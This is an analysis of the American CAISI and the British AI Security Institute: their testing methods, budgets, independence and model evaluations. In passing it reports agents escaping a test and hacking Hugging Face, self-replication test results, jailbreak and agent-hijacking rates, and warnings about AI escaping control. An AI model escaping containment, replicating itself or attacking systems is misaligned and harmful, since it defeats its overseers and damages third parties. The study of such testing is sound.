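The Commerce Department's own AI specialists, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), seem to have had little influence over its decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

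President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute was meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new purpose and its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". But he kept the testing of dangerous AI capabilities and also justified it on national security grounds.

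Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. This interpretation fits Lutnick's words better than CAISI's daily work, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it still tests frontier models as it did under Biden.

In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* contains a list of tasks almost identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

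### The new tasks

CAISI tests AI models before and after release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and no law requires the developers to act on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The new agreements built on earlier partnerships, whose terms had changed to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

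The tests are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which got roughly half the answers right. Even when the models recognised that an answer could help someone do harm, they usually gave it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

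The word "demonstrable" seems to exclude more speculative dangers, such as AI that escapes human control. That danger has since become easier to demonstrate. In October, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

CAISI also has to assess rivals' AI. Lutnick asked it to examine what foreign systems can do, how widely people use them and who is winning the international competition. It must also look for backdoors (hidden ways to control or misuse a system) and "malign foreign influence".

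The last two tasks are openly about American power. CAISI is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. This is the rule-export argument applied to voluntary standards. One such export might be a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person. CAISI put the draft out for comment in November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

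Some of these tasks make others harder. CAISI is the industry's main contact in government and can test unreleased models only if their developers agree, so it could lose access if it judges a model harshly. Its testing could also help the foreign regulators it is supposed to resist, because the EU could require American companies to use any reliable measure of uplift that CAISI publishes. Other countries are more likely to adopt standards from a body they consider neutral, but CAISI will find it hard to keep that reputation while seeking dominance and evaluating a rival's products.

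### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 30 September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The table combines figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

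| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software problems fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round safeguards | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| AI agents hijacked into sending phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) |
| Answers repeating misleading Communist Party narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

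The gaps were small in science and mathematics. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, so the political slant came from the models themselves and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the first claim better than the second. They showed that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but weak safeguards would be a reason to avoid any model, whether foreign or American.

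The finding on cost is the easiest to dispute. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones because one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. Cybernews points out that CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1 only with GPT-5-mini. Choosing a model with similar performance was reasonable, but one pair isn't enough to establish that American AI is generally cheaper. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so evidently many developers saw some advantage in them.

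The evaluation also used the label "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Readers abroad could reasonably wonder whether the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies, would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

### How CAISI graded Z.ai's models

CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust it. In September 2026, it assessed GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI judged it the best open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, but about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report on the previous version, explains how it calculates such gaps.

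CAISI combines many test results into a single scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI then looks for an earlier American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of four months.

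| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
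| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

CAISI took some care to be fair. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a mathematics prompt without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, and it reproduced two of the company's results. It also reported findings that favoured Z.ai. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

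GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI, but by only 6 on the public SWE-bench Verified. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on material from the public test, in which case PortBench is more accurate. But outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's choice of tasks happened to suit American models. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't exactly reflect what ordinary customers get.

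British tests are a useful check on CAISI's estimate, because Britain has less to gain than the United States from making Chinese models look weak. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, which is close to CAISI's figure.

The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the network had no active defenders and that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark.

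CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out political censorship and propaganda. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick why CAISI no longer published such findings when Trump's AI Action Plan had called for them (Khanna, 2026).

### What to do about Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had requested documents from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees concluded that Chinese models were already common in American business because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that much of China's progress came from distilling American models, often through fraudulent accounts.

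The committees compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. The comparison is only partly right, because a Chinese developer can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, although it can charge more for the next version. The committees say some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

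The report's recommendations fall into five groups, which mix security with industrial policy:

- Building an American alternative is mainly industrial policy. The committees complain that no American open-weight model offers what the market wants at the right price, which is a commercial problem even if it has security consequences.
- Finding out which models companies are running would help them respond to a flaw in any model. A disclosure rule that covered only Chinese ones would look more like protection.
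- Sharing information about threats and strengthening defences is the clearest security measure, and does little to favour American developers.
- Punishing illicit distillation protects American companies' investments and also slows a rival.
- Setting lasting rules with allies could serve either aim, depending on the rules.

Some of the committees' most alarming evidence concerns hackers, but limits on American businesses would hardly affect them. The committees cite breaches at several South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Banning that model from American offices would not have stopped the attack. Restrictions could also hurt defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that open-weight models helped the AI company Hugging Face fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July.

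Limits on business use make more sense as protection against backdoors and political bias. The committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect every difference in how Chinese models behave. That would be a reason to keep the models out of a power grid even after they pass CAISI's tests, but a weaker reason to keep them out of a restaurant's booking system.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The content of the standards would largely determine whether a policy of testing, standards and restrictions protects security or markets. For example, requiring every model used in a hospital to resist the same hijacking attacks would allow a Chinese model that passed and exclude an American one that failed. A standard that automatically excluded Chinese developers would shield American ones from competition, and test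 results would have little effect on which models were allowed.

### CAISI's weak position

Any such policy would need a capable testing body, but CAISI struggled in 2026. Congress gives it $10 million a year, far less than its British counterpart receives. A loan spread over two years brings its funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with the company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

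The White House made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented Trump's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and asked for it to get more money and responsibility. A company that has to submit to testing may well prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency.

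Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research. The halt was not complete, since its assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) all appeared after June. The focus on Chinese models may have an innocent explanation, because anyone can download an open-weight model, while American developers share unreleased ones in confidence. Even so, publishing mainly rivals' weaknesses makes CAISI look less like a neutral tester and gives American hospitals and banks little help in choosing among American products.

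CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. Trump has since replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

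Congress has considered giving CAISI a firmer legal basis, because its present duties aren't set out in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write those duties into law, raise CAISI's budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the independent auditors of the largest developers. Neither has passed. Some lawmakers would prefer to put CAISI in another department, such as Energy, because Commerce exists to promote growth, which could conflict with safety.

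A legal mandate would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI or quietly drop its duties. But it would not necessarily stop the White House from choosing a compliant director, and it would not remove the conflict between testing American companies and promoting them. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, will probably ask how CAISI's mission has changed and whether it has the staff and independence to do its work, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

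The administration is relying on companies to arrange their own checks. On 3 December the White House said that companies in Trump's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it. If CAISI had the power to license auditors, it could at least reject those that were too lenient.

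## The UK AI Security Institute and the argument that testing supports growth

Britain spends several times as much on its AI testing body as the United States spends on CAISI, but gives it no more legal power than CAISI has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies what the most advanced models can do and how they could cause harm. Ministers also defend it with the trust argument, that testing makes people confident enough to use AI and so makes the economy grow.

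The argument suits a country that gets most of its frontier AI from abroad. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs at a hearing in July 2026 that most of the government's effort went into spreading the use of AI, and that Britain wasn't trying to spend huge sums on its own frontier language model (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

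### Origins

The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, after an international summit at Bletchley Park. It was the world's first state-backed AI safety body, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

Developers agreed at the summit to submit new models to the institute, but Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to get early access to some models. In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name the developers that had refused it.

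A House of Lords committee thought the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety and risked falling behind competitors and depending on foreign technology companies, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). So the committee was already pressing for more attention to growth a year before the institute changed its name.

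### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the occasion, officials put growth in the title, although most of the text concerned weapons, hacking and crime. They made three announcements together:

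- The institute would concentrate on serious security risks, with a new team on criminal misuse and help from the Ministry of Defence's scientists.
- It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
- The government had signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, and wanted similar agreements with other developers.

Officials explained how the institute would help the economy in only one sentence. They promised that it would boost public confidence in AI, which would increase uptake and, in turn, growth. They gave no evidence for any of these steps.

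A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, made the agreement with Anthropic, so AISI did not become the company's partner in promoting AI. But the same department was now responsible for testing Anthropic's models and for finding uses for them. South Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict of interest.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to both houses (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. The institute's later output largely supports his claim. It still studies topics beyond security in the narrow sense, including whether AI could escape human control and how chatbots affect people's emotions and political views.

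The change may also have had a diplomatic purpose. The Trump administration disliked government work on bias and removed "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later. But nothing Kyle said shows that he chose the new name to please the administration.

### Money, staff and access

AISI began in the science and technology department and now answers to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which implies that AISI gets about $80 million, or around £60 million. Even counting CAISI's temporary loan, Transformer finds that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Narayan said AISI had over a hundred technical experts.

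In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, about two years' worth of its current budget.

AISI is also better connected than CAISI. When Transformer compared them in mid-2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had become its interim director in September 2025.

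AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October 2026 that it doesn't certify or approve models. It can't stop the release of a model it thinks is dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

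At the same hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would act on a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if it saw convincing evidence of danger, while OpenAI said it could pause training or cancel a release. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports, however, that the companies can't always switch off a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Each company would also decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing.

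Companies' willingness to cooperate may not be enough either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House had them withhold new models from AISI for 17 days that autumn.

### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes methods that range from automatic quizzes to experiments with people:

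| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Automatically graded tasks | The model answers science questions or solves hacking puzzles |
| Long written tasks | It writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, which graders score |
| Agent tasks | It tries to break into a simulated company network |
| Expert attacks on safeguards | Specialists try to make it answer requests that it should refuse |
| Uplift studies | Some volunteers work with AI and others with only the internet |
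| Studies of effects on users | Randomised trials measure whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot |

AISI usually repeats each automated task ten times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to avoid helping criminals.

When testers find a weakness, they tell the developer, who can fix it before release. Developers sometimes mention this work in the safety documents that accompany their models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may report its findings privately.

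AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers. Through the NCSC, hospital staff, for example, can get practical advice based on AISI's findings without reading the test results themselves.

Testing before release leaves a gap, because developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. AISI raised this in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

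### What two years of testing found

The Trends Report covers more than 30 models that AISI tested from November 2023 onwards. Some of its main results are:

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks completed that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
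| Success on simplified tests of self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Biology questions answered correctly, where experts with PhDs score 38% | About 23% (2022) | About 61% |

In an uplift study of people without a scientific background, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, not 94%.

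AISI also measured how long its specialists took to defeat models' safeguards. For certain kinds of harmful request, the time needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described "huge strides" in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The researchers were more cautious, noting that protection varied between models and that they had found weaknesses in every system they tested.

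Some of these results went out of date quickly. In late 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

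AISI had also seen no model try to replicate itself unprompted, and officials stressed that no model in its tests had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour. Within eight months, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The earlier finding may have been accurate for the models AISI tested, but businesses could not have learned much from it about the risk of such an incident.

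### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Such a claim can benefit a company because it makes the product sound powerful. AISI was able to check the claim independently.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

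The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

As in the later test of Kimi K3, nobody was defending these networks, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics also had doubts because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

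The evaluation was useful because it replaced a company's claim with numbers and included advice for organisations to install updates and control access to their systems. It gave them a reason to improve their defences without giving them a reason to trust AI.

### Does testing make people use AI?

The trust argument has four steps:

1. Testing makes AI safer.
2. People and firms become more confident in AI that an independent body has tested.
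3. They use it more because they are more confident.
4. The economy grows because they use it more.

There is good evidence that testing makes AI safer, because AISI finds weaknesses and developers fix some of them before release. Developers might have found some of these weaknesses themselves, and the fixes don't make any model completely safe.

It is much less clear that AISI's work makes people more confident. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. People can't gain confidence from tests they don't know about. The Trends Report also doesn't compare named developers, so a hospital can't use it to choose the model with the best safeguards.

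Many buyers also worry about different dangers from the ones AISI tests for. A company that wants to screen job applicants with AI may fear that the software will discriminate or make mistakes. AISI tests whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, which has little to do with the company's decision to buy the software, and Kyle said that AISI would not focus on bias.

Honest testing can reduce confidence. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI warned Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The government published the letter. The warning speaks well for AISI's integrity, but it would do little to reassure a business owner.

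The evidence that confidence in AI leads to greater use is mixed. Business minister Blair McDougall told MPs in July 2026 that adoption was often widespread but shallow. He mentioned a "trust issue" but also described firms that were still experimenting and learning how to use AI. Safety tests wouldn't help firms work out what to use AI for. One MP at the hearing recalled that a well-known company had asked Newcastle University for "AI" without knowing what it wanted to do with it.

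Many people use AI without waiting to be reassured. The Trends Report found that over a third of UK citizens had used it for emotional support or social interaction, which seems to require more trust than using it to write an email. Firms may be more careful than individuals, since they can be sued or lose customers when AI goes wrong. If so, better testing would mainly affect use in hospitals, banks and similar organisations.

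In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cite an OECD estimate that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over ten years. They calculate that this could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after a decade. Those figures assume the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after a decade.

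All of these figures estimate the effect of AI, not the effect of testing it. But even a small contribution from AISI would cover its cost. If AI adds only £12 billion a year and AISI's work is responsible for 0.5% of that, the benefit is £60 million, roughly what AISI costs. The claim that testing supports growth is therefore plausible, but it is very hard to test because an effect this small would be almost impossible to detect in economic statistics.

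Comparing Britain with other countries wouldn't settle whether testing supports growth, because the same models are available elsewhere. When AISI helps Anthropic fix a weakness, a French bank benefits as much as a British one. Governments therefore have good reason to share the cost of testing, but little reason to expect it to make Britain grow faster than its competitors.

In October 2026 ministers made a stronger argument for the extra £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports them saying that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks. This argument is stronger because a cyberattack that shuts a hospital or a port causes losses even if everyone trusts AI, and hacking is one of the subjects AISI knows most about. A month later an attack disrupted services at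 the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials believe AI tools enabled it.

### A market for AI assurance

Britain could gain more directly by selling AI assurance, which means independent checks that an AI system is trustworthy. AISI concentrates on frontier models, while private companies can check anything from a bank's chatbot to a hospital's diagnostic software. Their work fits the trust argument better because it includes the everyday problems that AISI leaves out.

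In September 2025 the government published a plan for the industry. It included an £11 million fund for new testing tools and the promise of a profession with its own code of ethics and, eventually, certificates, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the industry already provides 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and they cite the government's calculation that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. To reach that figure in five years, the industry would have to grow by about 80% a year. The forecast also looks high next to the government's estimate that all British AI companies together contributed £11.8 billion a year to the economy when it published the plan.

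AISI has helped the industry by giving away Inspect, its testing software, which several other national institutes and independent testers use. New companies don't have to build their own tools, and British ones can hire people who already know the software. But foreign competitors can download Inspect too, so Britain's advantage depends on whether expertise stays in the country.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which approved domestic firms would check AI for critical infrastructure. The security case is that a tester may learn where a power grid is vulnerable. The requirement would also guarantee British firms some customers. Extending it to ordinary public contracts would look more like protectionism, which is how critics see the EU's cloud proposal.

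A safety law could do more for the assurance industry than either measure, because companies have less reason to pay for an independent check if nobody requires one. The MPs' committee wants high-risk developers to have their safety claims independently verified, which would create immediate demand for assurance. Ministers who want growth therefore have a reason to support this regulation, although assurance companies would gain from it whether or not the checks made AI safer.

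### Is AISI independent enough?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the new name on the day Kyle announced it. Khlaaf (2025) warned that AISI's partnership with military scientists could lead to superficial checks that approve AI for defence use before it is ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry, and argued that frontier models could themselves endanger national security because attackers can exploit them or extract sensitive data.

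Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, said in the renaming announcement that the institute had focused on security from the start. That is a fair reply to the claim that the new name changed its mission, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's criticism, because an institute that has always worked on security can still be too close to the companies and departments that want to use AI.

Ties between government and developers have become closer since then. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's 2025 AI plan and chairs its research funding agency ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also promised £200 million of AI credits alongside a new government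 biosecurity laboratory, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*.

AISI's published work gives little sign that these ties have made it lenient. It has reported weaknesses in every system it tested and told the prime minister that existing safety methods may not be good enough. The greater danger may be that AISI withholds findings to protect its access to unreleased models. Like CAISI, it could lose that access if it embarrassed a developer, and outsiders can't tell whether that is why the Trends Report doesn't compare companies.

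### Why the promised AI law has not come

In January 2025 the government said it would consult on a law for the most powerful models and make AISI a statutory body. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to Clifford's plan, gave spring 2025 as the timetable. Officials presented the law as good for the economy because it would give companies "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". By November 2026 there was no such law.

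One reason is that ministers also came to see regulation as a threat to growth. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a member of the House of Lords said the government feared impeding growth and pointed to the damage regulation had done to innovation in Europe. The speaker disagreed and was urging ministers to act, so this is a critic's account of their reasons.

Ministers have also disagreed about what a law should do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham had become prime minister only in July, and two months later Narayan (2026) wrote to MPs that the full range of possible interventions was still under consideration.

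Britain's dependence on foreign developers makes the decision harder. Most companies that build the best models are in the United States or China, outside Britain's legal reach. Ministers could fine them or restrict their British business, but the companies might respond by withholding models from British customers. A law that gave AISI a right to see models could also reduce the informal cooperation it gets now.

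Industry opposition is a weaker explanation than it used to be. At the October 2026 hearing, Anthropic said safety rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI wanted at least some legal duties, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind and Meta did not support a binding framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already have large safety teams, so a law might cost them less than it would cost smaller rivals. Even so, their support makes it harder for ministers to argue that regulation would drive the leading developers away.

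Narayan defended the government's approach in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws protecting child workers had achieved little until parliament created factory inspectors in 1833, and concluded that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws. He is right, but AISI, unlike the first factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

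Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider better reporting of AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that the plans included no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers. Polo added that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* in ITPro.

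The government answered part of this criticism within two weeks by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If parliament passes it, access to models will no longer depend entirely on developers' consent. Adding powers to an existing bill is faster than writing a new one, but it gives MPs less opportunity to debate what the limits on AI should be.

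The MPs' committee wants a full AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its members think that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. They use this argument to justify much stricter rules than ministers have proposed. They identify ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to see models, verify safety claims or stop a release.

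The committee would give these powers to a new regulator and leave AISI as a source of technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation could help AISI's researchers stay on good terms with developers, who may speak more freely to people who can't punish them. But the regulator would rely on AISI's findings, so a developer with something to hide would have reason to be as careful with AISI as with the regulator.

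## Britain's attempt to turn AI testing into international influence

The inspection powers that British ministers proposed in October 2026 would make AISI less dependent on the goodwill of AI companies, but it would still need the American government's. A month earlier, AISI had lacked access to one of Anthropic's newest models, and the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back others until US officials had reviewed them. Yet that spring, a British minister had presented AISI as one of the strengths that would make Britain too useful for other countries to leave out.

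### The plan to become indispensable

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech at the defence think tank RUSI on 28 April, then technology secretary Liz Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year before, and that Britain needed more control over the technology. But she didn't want the country to build everything itself. She defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence in the areas that matter most, while still buying the best technology and welcoming foreign investment.

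Kendall argued that Britain would gain influence by becoming "an indispensable partner". The UK government's press release about the speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, went further, calling for Britain to concentrate on a few things that it does better than anyone and that are "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

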